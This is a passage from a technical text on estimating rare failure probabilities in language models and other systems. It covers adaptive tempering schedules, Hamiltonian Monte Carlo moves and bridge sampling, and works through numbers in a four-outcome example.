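*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses such levels to estimate how often a random prompt makes a model write at least 20,000 tokens. The prompts came from an artificial distribution over strings of about 40 tokens, so the result does not describe ordinary use. For Qwen3-14B, the longest tenth of the first 1,000 replies had at least 440 tokens. Among 1,000 prompts that met that threshold, the longest tenth of replies had at least 645.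 Among 1,000 prompts that met the 645-token threshold, about 331 produced at least 20,000 tokens, so the estimate was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.331, or 3.3 × 10⁻³. The run took 2,800 model calls, because each new set of 1,000 prompts included the 100 from the previous set that had met the new threshold. The run also estimates the probability of reaching each milder threshold, 10% for 440 tokens and 1% for 645, which is useful if the tester later redefines failure.

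### What each approach needs from the score

Hard levels use only the order of the scores, so they work equally well with a judge's probability of harm or its logit, as long as rounding does not make different scores equal. Tempering also uses the distances between scores, so it works better with the logit.

Tied scores cause trouble for hard levels. In the four-outcome example, suppose the algorithm keeps the best 30% of samples. Nine samples in ten have an excess of 3, so the cutoff is also 3. Every sample passes, but a program that multiplies its estimate by 0.3 at each level still does so, and the same thing happens at the next level. Keeping the best 10% is only slightly safer. In nearly half of all runs, fewer than 100 of 1,000 samples have an excess of 2 or less, so every sample again passes and the estimate comes out ten times too low. Eshra and colleagues acknowledge that ties can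 bias the probability recorded for each level and that their code does not correct for this. The correction would be to move the level to the next distinct score and record the share of samples that actually passes. Tempering does not need this correction, because Z(β) changes smoothly with β even when the score has only four values.

Like tempering, hard levels need a score that leads toward failure. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) regard writing this score by hand as the bottleneck of subset simulation. In *SCARCE*, they instead compute it from learned embeddings, the lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent its input. They require the share of real failures among the cases past a level to rise as the level gets stricter.

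Hard levels can also trap a chain in one group of failures. If safer cases separate two groups, a chain making small moves cannot cross between them once the level excludes those cases. Under a soft penalty it can still cross, though less often as β rises. The soft penalty also has a gradient that the sampler can follow.

*Multilevel Sequential Importance Sampling for Rare Event Estimation* (Wagner, Latz and colleagues, 2019) studies failures in simulations of physical systems, and saves computation by running the early steps on a coarse simulator and the later ones on a fine one. It uses soft distributions, which give every case some probability. With hard levels, a case can pass on the fine simulator without having passed on the coarse one. This breaks the method's assumption that each set of passing cases lies inside the one before, so the estimator needs an extra correction factor. A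 tester who scores early samples with a cheap judge and later ones with an expensive judge would face the same difficulty.

They multiply the base density by Φ(−(f(x) − γ)/σ) rather than by an exponential penalty. Here Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and the width σ shrinks at each step. A case at the threshold gets a factor of one half, and failures get between one half and one, depending on how far past the threshold they are. Failures therefore no longer appear in the same proportions as under the base density, so the last step has to reweight them instead of only counting them.

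### Choosing the next β from the current samples

The adaptive rule of Sinha and colleagues uses two averages over the N samples from the current distribution Pₖ. One is the current failing fraction, aₖ. The other predicts the next ratio of masses. Moving from βₖ to a larger β multiplies the density of each case by exp(−(β − βₖ)e(x)), so the average of that factor over the samples,

bₖ(β) = (1/N) Σ exp(−(β − βₖ) e(xᵢ)),

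estimates the new mass divided by the old one. It equals 1 at β = βₖ and falls steadily toward aₖ as β grows, because only the failures keep their full weight.

The rule takes the largest β that satisfies two conditions:

bₖ(β) ≥ α and aₖ/bₖ(β) ≤ s.

The ratio bₖ(β) must be at least α, a constant smaller than s, which limits the size of each step. The quotient aₖ/bₖ(β) is the expected failing fraction at the new β, since the mass on the failures stays the same while the total mass shrinks. The algorithm caps this fraction at s so that it stops there instead of tempering further than it needs to. The two conditions require bₖ(β) to be at least the larger of α and aₖ/s. Because bₖ only decreases, it crosses this bound once, and binary search finds the crossing point. The search takes almost no compute because it reuses stored scores and makes no new calls to the model or the judge.

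With α = 0.3 and s = 0.5 in the four-outcome example, the search for the first β can start between 0 and 1. At β = 0.5 the ratio is 0.240, which is below α, so the first β must be smaller. The ratio is 0.488 at 0.25 and 0.342 at 0.375, both above α, so the first β must be larger than 0.375. Continuing to halve the interval gives 0.421. The table shows the whole sequence, computed from the exact probabilities rather than from random samples. Its last column gives the effective sample size, a measure of how evenly weight is spread across the reweighted samples, as a percentage of N.

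| Step | β | Ratio to previous mass | Excess 0 (failures) | Excess 1 | Excess 2 | Excess 3 | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0.1% | 0.9% | 9.0% | 90.0% | – |
| 1 | 0.421 | 0.300 | 0.33% | 2.0% | 12.9% | 84.8% | 96% |
| 2 | 0.856 | 0.300 | 1.1% | 4.2% | 18.0% | 76.6% | 93% |
| 3 | 1.320 | 0.300 | 3.7% | 8.9% | 23.8% | 63.6% | 87% |
| 4 | 1.852 | 0.300 | 12.3% | 17.4% | 27.3% | 42.9% | 74% |
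| 5 | 2.639 | 0.300 | 41.2% | 26.5% | 18.9% | 13.5% | 51% |
| 6 | 2.848 | 0.823 | 50.0% | 26.1% | 15.1% | 8.8% | 96% |

α limits the first five steps, each of which multiplies the failing fraction by 1/0.3, bringing it to 0.412. A sixth step of that size would push the fraction past 100%, so s limits the sixth step instead, and the ratio must be at least 0.412/0.5, or 0.823. The product of the six ratios and the final failing fraction is 0.3⁵ × 0.823 × 0.5 = 0.001, the true failure probability.

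With 1,000 real samples, the numbers would vary slightly. The first set might contain no failures, but this would hardly affect the first β, which depends almost entirely on the other samples. At the end, the measured failing fraction might be 49% instead of 50%, and the algorithm would then take one more very small step. The predicted ratios are only rough, and bridge sampling estimates replace them once the next distribution has been sampled.

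### How many steps it takes

Each full step covers the same distance on a logarithmic scale, so the number of steps is about log p / log α. Sinha and colleagues prove a more exact version for large samples and well-mixed chains, in which the count is the whole-number part of log p / log α, plus one if p divided by α to that power is below s. In the example, the quotient is 5.74 and 0.001/0.3⁵ is 0.41, which is below s = 0.5, so there are six steps. A one-in-a-million failure takes 11 steps and a one-in-a-billion failure takes 17, whereas plain sampling would need a thousand times as many draws for the rarer failure.

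The formula also fits their experiments. The simulation counts they report correspond to 7 steps for a rocket with a failure probability of 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, where log p / log α is 6.9, and 11 steps for the two-dimensional problem with a failure probability of 3.6 × 10⁻⁶, where it is 10.4. *Bayesian Updating and Uncertainty Quantification using Sequential Tempered MCMC* (Catanach and Beck, 2018) gives the same logarithmic count for subset simulation, with the share of samples kept at each level in place of α.

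### Why a fixed schedule does worse

Values of β fixed in advance may not suit the scale of the judge's scores. In the four-outcome example, values of 1, 2 and 3 happen to work, giving ratios of 0.061, 0.099 and 0.29 and a final failing fraction of 56%. Suppose the same judge used a scale ten times as wide, so that the excess was 0, 10, 20 or 30. At β = 1, almost all the weight would then fall on the one sample in a thousand that fails, if the sampler had drawn one. On a scale ten times as narrow, failures would make up only 0.24% of the distribution after all three steps. The adaptive rule would divide or multiply its values of β by ten and take the same six steps in every case.

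Others have had the same difficulty with schedules set by hand. *PASOA* (2024), a method for designing experiments, uses an adaptive schedule because choosing one manually is hard and can give disappointing results. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) uses a sampler that starts with a failure region enlarged by a hand-picked value of 5 and shrinks it to the true one. The first target may be hard to reach if the enlargement is too small, but too large an enlargement wastes training on cases that have little to do with the final failures. A fixed schedule is reasonable when the tester has run the adaptive rule on a similar system and can reuse its values of β.

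*Bayesian parameter identification in Cahn-Hilliard models for biological growth* (2018) notes that adaptation biases estimates of a normalising constant, because the same samples both choose the step and estimate its size. Sinha and colleagues show that the chosen values of β approach fixed numbers as N grows, so the bias disappears in large samples, but their result does not show how large the bias is at N = 1,000.

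### The rule based on effective sample size

Most samplers of this family choose β by the effective sample size, which for weights w₁ to w_N is

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

ESS ranges from 1, when one sample has all the weight, to N, when all the weights are equal. The rule picks the β at which ESS falls to a chosen share of N, again by bisection on stored scores. Some papers instead fix the coefficient of variation of the weights (cv, their standard deviation divided by their mean). *Multilevel Sequential² Monte Carlo for Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2017) shows that this is the same rule, because ESS = N/(1 + cv²). *Accelerated Sequential Posterior Inference via Reuse for Gravitational-Wave Analyses* (2025) applies the ESS rule with a target that can rise from 50% of N in the early steps to 80% in the late ones.

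With hard levels, the ratio and ESS rules are equivalent. Every weight is 0 or 1, so if 30% of the samples pass, the ratio is 0.3 and ESS is 30% of N. With the soft penalty, the two rules can differ greatly. Every weight lies between 0 and 1, so its square is never larger than the weight itself, and ESS/N is therefore at least as large as the ratio bₖ. A floor of 0.3 on the ratio thus guarantees an ESS of at least 30% of N. In the table, ESS never drops below 51% of N. It is 96% in the first step because 90% of the samples have the same excess and so get the same weight.

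An ESS rule would use that slack to take longer steps. With a target of 50%, the first β in the example is 1.11 instead of 0.421, and the failing fraction rises to 2.2%, 14% and 46% over the first three steps. A last step, capped at 50%, brings the total to four steps instead of six.

The longer steps carry a risk that ESS does not reveal. At each step, the sampler draws a new set of cases from the old one in proportion to their weights, so a heavily weighted case appears several times. No weight exceeds 1, and the ratio rule keeps the average weight at or above α, so each case gets at most 1/α copies on average, or about 3.3. In the first step of the ESS rule, the average weight is 0.046, so a failing case gets about 22 copies. A set of 1,000 may contain only one such case, and all the failures in the next set would then descend from it. The overall ESS is still 50%, because the failures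 carry only a small part of the weight at that stage.

The ESS rule can also fail completely if the scores are too coarse. *On the Convergence of Adaptive Sequential Monte Carlo Methods* (2013) proves that ESS falls steadily as β grows, provided the samples' scores differ. If a safe model's first 1,000 answers all get the same score, ESS stays at N for every β, so the ESS rule doesn't limit the step, but the ratio rule still does.

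The ratio rule also has a practical advantage, because a tester who can roughly guess p can plan for about log p / log α steps. *Efficient Sequential Monte-Carlo Samplers for Bayesian Inference* (2015) notes that under an ESS rule the number of steps depends on the problem and is not known beforehand. The ratio rule seems the safer default for rare failures. The ESS rule makes more sense when each step takes a great deal of computation and the starting samples already include a fair number of cases close to failure.

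### Setting α and s

For a one-in-a-million failure, the sequence takes about 3 steps at α = 0.01, 6 at 0.1, 11 at 0.3 and 20 at 0.5. Fewer steps mean fewer simulations, but each step changes the distribution more, and a single case can get up to 100 copies at α = 0.01, compared with two at α = 0.5. Sinha and colleagues tried these four values and chose 0.3, mainly because the warping network, which they retrain at every step, was hard to train when α was very small.

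This is weak evidence for a general default. They tuned α on the two-dimensional problem and then kept it for every other experiment, and a tester who does not use warping has no network to train. Any value from 0.1 to 0.5 is defensible, and the better choice depends on how well the MCMC moves spread the copies out after each step. If the copies spread slowly, a larger α leaves fewer of them to separate. No known formula gives the best value for the related ESS target either, since *Bayesian parameter identification in Cahn-Hilliard models for biological growth* described it as an open research question in 2018.

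The stopping fraction s matters less. At s = 0.5, a final set of 1,000 independent samples contains about 500 failures, and counting them adds a relative standard error of 3.2%. At one third, the lowest value that the step-count theorem allows, this error is 4.5%. Raising s to 0.9 would reduce it to 1.1%, but the tempering would have to go further. The other factors in the product usually contribute more of the error.

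## Moving samples toward failure

Once the algorithm has chosen the next β, it has to turn its samples from the current distribution into samples from the next one. To do this, Sinha and colleagues weight each sample, resample in proportion to the weights, and move every copy by MCMC so that identical copies separate.

### Weighting and resampling

Each case has weight exp(−(βₖ₊₁ − βₖ)e(x)), the factor from the adaptive rule, and resampling draws N cases with replacement in proportion to these weights. In the first step of the four-outcome example, a failing case gets 3.3 copies on average and a case with an excess of 3 gets 0.94. After resampling, all N cases count equally and approximate the new distribution.

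*Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2023) uses the same soft penalty to estimate how often random noise changes an image classifier's answer, but resamples differently. It keeps each case with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight in the set, and replaces the discarded cases with copies of randomly chosen survivors. (The text gives this as the probability of discarding a case, but the pseudocode uses it as the probability of keeping one.) If all the weights are equal, this rule keeps every case, whereas drawing with replacement loses about 37% by chance. The rule does worse when a few cases have much larger weights than the others. In the first step of the four-outcome example, it would discard 70% of a set that contains a failure, compared with 37% for drawing with replacement.

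Neither rule creates new cases, so resampling alone cannot reach a rare failure. In the toy example with failure at x ≤ −4, the lowest of 1,000 draws is usually about −3.2. As β rises, copies of that draw fill the set, and none of them fails. The algorithm never reaches its stopping fraction and keeps multiplying the estimate by 0.3 at every step. MCMC moves solve this by spreading the copies out, some of them to values below −3.2. The moves leave the new distribution unchanged, so they do not undo the resampling.

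### Position, momentum and acceptance

In many dimensions, basic MCMC has to make very small random changes, or the chain will reject most proposals. Successive changes also partly cancel. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) makes longer moves by following the slope of the density. Duane, Kennedy, Pendleton and Roweth introduced it in 1987 for particle-physics simulations.

Neal (2011), in *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics*, compares it to a puck sliding without friction over a surface of varying height. The puck's position is the case x. The height of the surface is U(x) = −log ρ(x), so likely cases lie in the valleys. The puck also has a momentum v, with one number for each coordinate of x, and its total energy is

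H(x, v) = U(x) + |v|²/2.

Each move begins by drawing v afresh from a standard normal distribution, which amounts to giving the puck a random push. The algorithm then follows the puck for one or more steps of length ε. The usual method, leapfrog, updates the momentum by half a step, the position by a full step and the momentum by another half step:

v ← v − (ε/2)∇U(x), then x ← x + εv, then v ← v − (ε/2)∇U(x).

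Here ∇U is the gradient, the list of slopes of U in each coordinate. At the end, the algorithm reverses the sign of v, so that the same procedure would lead back to the start. It accepts the new position with probability min(1, exp(H_old − H_new)) and otherwise stays at the old one. An exact simulation of the puck would keep H constant and so accept every move. Leapfrog makes small errors in H, and the acceptance rule corrects for them. If ε is too large, the errors grow without bound. For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, this happens when ε exceeds 2σ.

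HMC's advantage over random changes grows with the number of dimensions d. Neal shows that the number of steps needed to reach a nearly independent case grows in proportion to d for random changes, but only to d^(1/4) for HMC. A hundredfold increase in dimension takes 100 times as many random steps but only about 3.2 times as many leapfrog steps. Neal assumes the coordinates are independent, which rarely holds in practice. HMC also needs continuous inputs, so it cannot act directly on text.

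### Rotations and kicks

For a tempered distribution, U has two parts: −log ρ0(x), which comes from the base distribution, and the penalty βe(x). Sinha and colleagues treat them separately, using a variant called split HMC. If the base distribution is standard normal, the first part is |x|²/2, and the puck's motion under it has an exact solution. Position and momentum rotate into each other:

x ← x cos ε + v sin ε and v ← v cos ε − x sin ε (both using the old x and v).

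The penalty enters as a half-kick to the momentum before the rotation and another one after it. Each half-kick is

v ← v − (ε/2)β∇f(x) if f(x) > γ,

and there is no kick if the case already fails. Outside the failure set, the kicks push the puck toward lower scores. Inside it, the penalty is zero and only the rotation remains.

In the toy case, the slope of the score is 1. With β = 3 and ε = π/8, a case at x = −2 has H = 8.5 whether its momentum v is −1 or 1. If v = −1, the half-kick changes the momentum to −1.59 and the rotation moves the case to −2.46. H ends at 8.48, and the algorithm accepts the move because H has fallen. If v = 1, the case moves away from failure, to −1.69. H rises by 0.012, so the algorithm accepts the move with probability 98.8%. The error is larger when a path crosses into the failure set, because it gets the first half-kick but not the second. For example, a case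 that starts at −3.8 with v = −1 reaches −4.12, H rises by 0.16, and the acceptance probability is 85%.

β controls how much the moves explore likely cases and how much they lower the score. At β = 0 there are no kicks, the algorithm accepts every move, and the samples simply explore the base distribution. For larger β, the toy case shows the balance exactly. Among passing cases the tempered density is proportional to exp(−x²/2 − βx), which is part of a normal curve centred on −β. Samples therefore gather around −1 when β = 1 and around −3 when β = 3. Once β exceeds 4, the density peaks at the threshold, because past that point the penalty vanishes and only the base density remains, favouring cases nearer zero. This is why the samples collect among the most likely failures rather than the most extreme ones.

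The exact rotation requires a normal base distribution, but many other distributions can be converted to a normal one. Tit and colleagues study noise that is uniform between −c and c. They draw a standard normal x for each pixel and set the noise to c(2Φ(x) − 1), where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function. The sampler works on x, and the classifier receives the converted noise. Sinha and colleagues instead train a normalising flow, an invertible neural network that maps samples from each tempered distribution to approximately normal ones.

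### Why following the gradient gives the wrong probability

Moving every sample down the gradient of the score, with no momentum or acceptance rule, would reach failures sooner, but the samples would no longer reflect how probable those failures are. Each step replaces x with g(x) = x − η∇f(x), where η is the step size, and this map can squeeze or stretch the space. For example, if f(x) = x²/2 in one dimension and η = 0.5, the map halves every x. If x is standard normal, 95% of samples lie between −1 and 1 after one step, compared with 68% under the original distribution.

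The standard correction multiplies the density by the factor by which the map shrinks volume, which is 2 in this example. In general, the factor is one over the absolute determinant of I − η∇²f(x), where I is the identity matrix and ∇²f is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. A problem with 100 dimensions, such as the rocket landing, has 5,050 distinct second derivatives at every point. Sinha and colleagues consider computing them for simulators to require an unacceptable amount of computation, and the derivatives may not exist.

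In their two-dimensional example, descent squeezes the samples onto two diagonal lines. The score is f(x) = −min(|x₁|, x₂), and the correction fails even though the Hessian is easy to compute. A downhill step raises x₂ if x₂ is smaller than |x₁|, and otherwise raises |x₁|. The Hessian is zero except on the lines where the slope changes, so the formula gives a factor of 1, meaning no squeezing. But with η = 0.5, the points (2.0, 1.9) and (1.5, 2.4) both move to (2.0, 2.4). The step makes two separate regions overlap, and the Hessian does not reflect this overlap.

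Descent can give a valid estimate if the transformations that move the samples are invertible and the algorithm tracks the samples' density. *Stein Variational Rare Event Simulation* (2023) passes samples through a series of invertible, gradient-driven transformations and uses the tracked densities to weight the samples in an unbiased importance sampling estimate.

### Why HMC needs no second derivatives

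HMC also follows the gradient, but applies it to the momentum. A half-kick leaves x unchanged and changes v by an amount that depends only on x. In one dimension, the matrix of derivatives for the pair (x, v) has rows (1, 0) and (−c, 1), with c = (ε/2)β∇²f(x). Its determinant is 1 for any c, so the second derivative doesn't affect volume. A rotation also preserves volume. A move that squeezes the samples together in position therefore spreads them out in momentum by the same factor.

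The acceptance rule therefore needs no volume correction. It compares H at the two ends of the path, which requires the score at each end but no second derivatives. *Understanding the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo through its Physics Fundamentals and Examples* (2025) points out that a method that did not preserve volume would have to compute a determinant for every proposal.

Neural networks complicate this slightly because many of them use ReLU units, whose slope jumps at zero. The penalty has a similar kink at the failure threshold. *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on ReLU Neural Networks is Inefficient* (2024) proves that leapfrog remains reversible as long as the gradient is a well-defined, deterministic function. Sinha and colleagues argue that the sampler is still correct in the long run if the kinks have zero probability. However, kinks make the sampler less efficient, because the error in H is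 larger when a path crosses one, as in the step from −3.8 to −4.12.

### Step length and number of moves

Sinha and colleagues used 1,000 samples and gave each one eight moves per tempering step. On the two-dimensional problem they tried 4, 8, 12 and 16 moves and found that more than eight brought little benefit. They set the initial step length to π divided by the number of moves in each case. A rotation by π takes x to −x, which they regard as the farthest a path can go, and a rotation by 2π returns it to x.

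Their pseudocode draws a new momentum for each move and takes only one step with it. HMC with a single step is also known as the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, or a Langevin move. Using a single step loses part of the advantage of momentum, because successive moves don't keep the same direction. At β = 0, eight such moves of length π/8 leave a correlation of 0.53 between a sample's first and last positions. Four steps of that length with the same momentum would make a quarter turn and leave no correlation.

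The algorithm adjusts ε to keep the acceptance rate between 0.4 and 0.8. If the rate r over a round of eight moves falls outside this range, the algorithm multiplies sin ε by exp((r − C)/2), where C is the limit that r crossed. At ε = π/8, a rate of 0.9 lengthens the step by about 5%, and a rate of 0.2 shortens it by about 10%. The step ε cannot exceed π/2. The range includes 0.65, which Neal derives as the best rate for HMC in high dimensions. For random changes, he derives 0.23.

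A chain can have a good overall acceptance rate and still miss a region that holds much of the probability. Neal warns that a step length suited to one region may be unstable in another, and the chain may then never enter the second region. This matters for failure sets, which are often narrow. His remedy is to draw the step length ε at random at the start of each path, so that some paths use short steps.

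### What gradients gain

Tit and colleagues provide the clearest comparison, because they ran the same algorithm with full HMC, Langevin and random moves. They also ran the multilevel splitting method of *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018), which uses random moves. To account for the extra computation gradients require, they counted each gradient as two calls to the model.

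On a linear test problem with a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, gradients helped only when the number of calls was small. At 10⁻¹², they helped at every number of calls tested, and random moves did badly. The difference was also large for a network that classifies 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. With noise of up to 0.15 per pixel, its failure probability was about 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶. This reference value came from a long HMC run, but the other methods also approached it as the number of moves grew. HMC came close to it with five moves per step, whereas splitting needed at least 500. For ResNet18, a larger image classifier with a failure probability of about 10⁻⁸ on the image tested, splitting gave an estimate of zero even with many samples and moves.

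Estimates from too few random moves were nearly always too low, even though the method is unbiased in theory. An unbiased estimator can be too low in most runs if it is far too high in the rest. For example, an estimator that returns a tenth of the true value in nine runs out of ten, and 9.1 times the true value in the other run, is right on average, but a tester who runs it once will most likely conclude that the system is ten times safer than it is.

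Langevin moves did slightly better than full HMC on the digit network. Tit and colleagues suspect that their automatic choice of path length was far from optimal. Until someone tunes the path length better, Sinha and colleagues' single-step move looks like a reasonable default.

The results of Sinha and colleagues are less favourable to gradients. Without warping, their method had a lower error than splitting on four of six problems and a higher error on two. The two methods also differ in their penalties and in how they combine the steps, and the comparison rests on ten trials per problem. On MountainCar, where the failures occupy a thin, curved region, both methods did worse than plain sampling. Gradients evidently do not help much when the region's shape is too awkward for the moves to follow. Warping addresses this difficulty.

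### Moving without gradients

Many systems return a score but no gradient. The simplest response is to leave out the kicks and keep the rotation, which gives the random move that Tit and colleagues tested. They write it as

x′ = (x + sG)/√(1 + s²),

where G is a fresh standard normal draw and s sets the size of the move. With s = tan ε, this is the same as rotating x by ε. The move leaves the normal base distribution unchanged, so the acceptance probability depends only on the penalty: min(1, exp(−β(e(x′) − e(x)))). Statisticians call this the preconditioned Crank–Nicolson move.

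Because such moves find failures slowly, Eshra and Papakonstantinou (2025), in *Gradient-free Importance Sampling Scheme for Efficient Reliability Estimation*, add a discovery stage that first looks for failures, including failures in separate regions, and starts the chains from them. The method then samples from one approximate target, instead of a sequence of distributions, and corrects the result by importance sampling. It builds on a gradient-based approach from *A direct Hamiltonian MCMC approach for reliability estimation* (2019), which compared favourably with subset simulation on a series of engineering benchmarks.

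The other option is to estimate the gradient from a surrogate, a fast-running model fitted to past runs. Sinha and colleagues did this for CarRacing, whose image renderer makes it impossible to calculate gradients directly. They fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model that represents known scores as a smooth surface, to the latest 1,000 simulations and refitted it after each round of moves. They used the surrogate's gradient for the kicks and the real simulator's score in the acceptance rule.

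This division keeps the sampler correct even when the surrogate is poor. As long as the surrogate stays fixed during the move, a kick computed from the wrong slope still depends only on x, so it preserves volume and the path is still reversible. Errors in the slope only reduce the acceptance rate. If the surrogate gave the slope the wrong sign in the toy case, a move from x = −2 with v = 1 and β = 3 would end at −1.24 instead of −1.69, and the acceptance rule would reject it 99% of the time.

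Sinha and colleagues also suggest using the surrogate to compute the score itself in some moves, which would save simulator runs. Those moves would follow the surrogate's predictions of failure, so a failure region missing from the surrogate could lose its samples. A tester with enough compute for the simulator runs should use the true score in every acceptance decision.

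## Estimating each step by bridge sampling

After the moves, the algorithm has N samples from every distribution in the sequence and must estimate the ratio of masses Zₖ/Zₖ₋₁ for each step. The adaptive rule's rough estimate is 0.3 on every full step, whatever the true ratio, because the rule chooses βₖ to make that estimate equal α. Bridge sampling replaces it with an estimate that also includes the samples from Pₖ, which were not used to choose βₖ.

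### The bridge identity

Gelman and Meng (1998), in *Simulating Normalizing Constants*, derive the method from importance sampling by adding a third density, ρB, that lies between the two neighbours and overlaps both. If ZB is its total mass, then

Zₖ/Zₖ₋₁ = (ZB/Zₖ₋₁) / (ZB/Zₖ).

ZB is the integral of ρB. Multiplying and dividing by ρₖ₋₁ inside the integral turns it into Zₖ₋₁ times the average of ρB/ρₖ₋₁ over Pₖ₋₁, and the same step works for Pₖ. Therefore

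Zₖ/Zₖ₋₁ = (average of ρB/ρₖ₋₁ over Pₖ₋₁) / (average of ρB/ρₖ over Pₖ).

The estimator Êₖ replaces the two exact averages with sample averages. The algorithm doesn't need to know ZB, which cancels, and it evaluates ρB without drawing samples from it. Each set of samples only has to overlap with the intermediate density ρB, which is closer than the other distribution.

Bennett reached the same identity from physics. As Gelman and Meng explain it, he imagined a chain that holds a case fixed and tries to switch between two systems. In equilibrium the switches in the two directions balance, so the ratio of the two acceptance rates equals the ratio of normalising constants. Averaging the acceptance probabilities over samples from each system gives that ratio without running the chain.

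### One-sided, geometric and optimal bridges

The identity holds for any bridge that overlaps both neighbours, but the error depends on which bridge is used. Let δ = βₖ − βₖ₋₁ be the increase in β, and let e be the excess score of a case.

Setting ρB = ρₖ gives one-sided importance sampling. The denominator is then exactly 1, so the estimate is the average of exp(−δe) over the samples from Pₖ₋₁ and doesn't use the samples from Pₖ.

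Sinha and colleagues use the geometric bridge, ρB = √(ρₖ₋₁ρₖ), which in tempering is the density with β halfway between its values at the two steps. The numerator is the average of exp(−δe/2) over the samples from Pₖ₋₁, and the denominator is the average of exp(+δe/2) over the samples from Pₖ. In the first step of the four-outcome example, δ is 0.421. A case with an excess of 3 has a one-sided weight of 0.283. With the geometric bridge, its weight is 0.532 in the numerator or 1.881 in the denominator. The exact averages are 0.546 and 1.819, and dividing the first by the second gives the true ratio of 0.300.

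The bridge with the smallest error for large, independent samples is a weighted harmonic mean of the two normalised densities. With N samples on each side it is proportional to

pₖ₋₁pₖ / (pₖ₋₁ + pₖ).

Normalising the densities requires the ratio r = Zₖ/Zₖ₋₁, which is the unknown. Meng and Wong (1996), in *Simulating Ratios of Normalizing Constants via a Simple Identity*, solve this by iteration. In the notation for tempering, with l = exp(−δe) for each case, one round is

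new r = (average of l/(l + r) over Pₖ₋₁) / (average of 1/(l + r) over Pₖ).

They prove that every round brings r closer to a single limit, from any positive starting value, and that this limit has the smallest possible large-sample error. The value after each round is already a consistent estimate, because the identity holds even for a bridge built from a wrong guess of r. Micaletto (2026) adds in *Overlap, Not Moments* that the iteration converges faster as the samples grow, so a few rounds should be enough. No round needs a new call to the model or the judge, since l depends only on stored scores.

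The optimal bridge can also be read as a classifier. If we label each sample by the distribution it came from and fit a logistic regression in which only the intercept is free, the fitted intercept gives the optimal bridge estimate of log r. Micaletto credits this result to Geyer and later statisticians.

### How overlap determines the error

The overlap of two neighbours is the Bhattacharyya coefficient

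G = ∫ √(pₖ₋₁(x) pₖ(x)) dx,

or the corresponding sum when there are finitely many cases. It equals 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that share no cases. In terms of masses, it is ZB/√(Zₖ₋₁Zₖ) for the geometric bridge.

The error of one geometric-bridge ratio follows directly. Each term in the numerator is the square root of ρₖ/ρₖ₋₁. Its mean is ZB/Zₖ₋₁ and the mean of its square is Zₖ/Zₖ₋₁. The variance divided by the squared mean is therefore Zₖ₋₁Zₖ/ZB² − 1, which is 1/G² − 1. The denominator has the same relative variance by symmetry. When N is large, the relative variances of two independent averages add in their quotient, so the relative mean-square error is

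(2/N)(1/G² − 1).

In the first step of the example, G is about 0.9965 and the geometric bridge's error is 0.014/N, compared with 0.038/N for one-sided importance sampling. But the bridge uses N samples from each side, twice as many in total. Importance sampling with 2N samples from Pₖ₋₁ would have an error of 0.019/N, so the bridge's error is only about a quarter lower for the same number of samples. However, the tempering algorithm has to draw samples from both sides anyway. The optimal bridge reduces the error to 0.0139/N, about 2% lower than the geometric bridge's.

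The three choices give very different errors when neighbours are far apart. If the example went from β = 0 to β = 3 in a single step, where G is only 0.41, the squared relative error would be 321/N for one-sided importance sampling, 9.7/N for the geometric bridge and 6.3/N for the optimal bridge. With 1,000 samples on each side, the relative standard errors would be 57%, 10% and 8%, though in practice the sampler could not produce 1,000 good samples at β = 3 in one step. Meng and Wong find the same pattern for two normal distributions with equal spread and 100 draws in all. When the centres are two standard deviations apart, the relative standard errors are 73%, 26% and 22%. At three standard deviations they are 900%, 58% and 40%, and at five even the optimal bridge has an error of 144%. No choice of bridge can make up for missing overlap. *Estimation of ratios of normalizing constants using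 stochastic approximation* (2024) notes that the optimal variance grows to infinity as the overlap vanishes.

Micaletto derives a sample-size requirement from this dependence. The number of draws the optimal bridge needs is inversely proportional to a measure of the overlap between the two distributions. This measure lies between half and all of the error rate of the best possible classifier for guessing which distribution a case came from. In the example, this classifier is wrong 47% of the time for the first step, where the two sets of samples are nearly indistinguishable, and 8% of the time for the single step to β = 3. In the worst case the requirement cannot be relaxed, because with too few draws the estimate has a substantial chance of being zero or infinite.

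The adaptive rule keeps the steps away from this region. Every tempering weight exp(−δe) lies between 0 and 1, so its square root is at least as large as the weight itself. Therefore G² is at least the ratio Zₖ/Zₖ₋₁, which the rule keeps at or above α. With α = 0.3, G is never below about 0.55, apart from sampling error in the rule. G reaches this minimum only with hard levels, where bridge sampling has no advantage because every case in the next distribution has the same density in both distributions. The denominator is then constant, and the estimate is the share of samples that pass.

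### Whether to use the optimal bridge

The geometric and optimal bridges differ little at the overlaps that the adaptive rule produces. However, if the score has no upper limit, neither do the terms exp(+δe/2) in the geometric bridge's denominator, so a single very safe case left among the tempered samples can dominate the average and pull the ratio down. The optimal bridge limits this effect because its terms cannot exceed 1/r.

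The optimal bridge weights the two sets of samples by their sizes, but MCMC samples are correlated, so a set of them is worth fewer independent draws than its size. If one set is worth far fewer independent draws than the other, the weights are wrong. Meng and Wong conclude that a non-optimal bridge may be the better choice when the ratio of the two effective sizes is uncertain by more than a factor of about five, at least for distributions that are not too far apart. Adaptive tempering gives both sets the same N and the same number of moves, so an error that large seems unlikely, except perhaps in the first step, where the samples from P0 are fully independent. The optimal bridge is probably the safer default for scores with long tails. Both bridges use the same stored scores, so a tester can compute both estimates and look more closely at any step where the estimates differ noticeably.

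### The error of the whole product

For a run with K tempering steps, Sinha and colleagues derive the relative mean-square error of the estimate of p when N is large:

(2/N) Σ (1/Gₖ² − 1) − (2/N) Σ (Cₖ − 1) + (1 − s)/(sN).

The first sum runs over all K steps and adds up the errors of the separate ratios. The last term is the relative variance of the failing fraction, which is close to s when the algorithm stops. The sum in the middle runs over the first K − 1 steps, and it is there because the samples from Pₖ serve twice, in the denominator of Êₖ and in the numerator of Êₖ₊₁. Cₖ measures how the two uses move together:

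Cₖ = G(Pₖ₋₁, Pₖ₊₁) / (Gₖ Gₖ₊₁).

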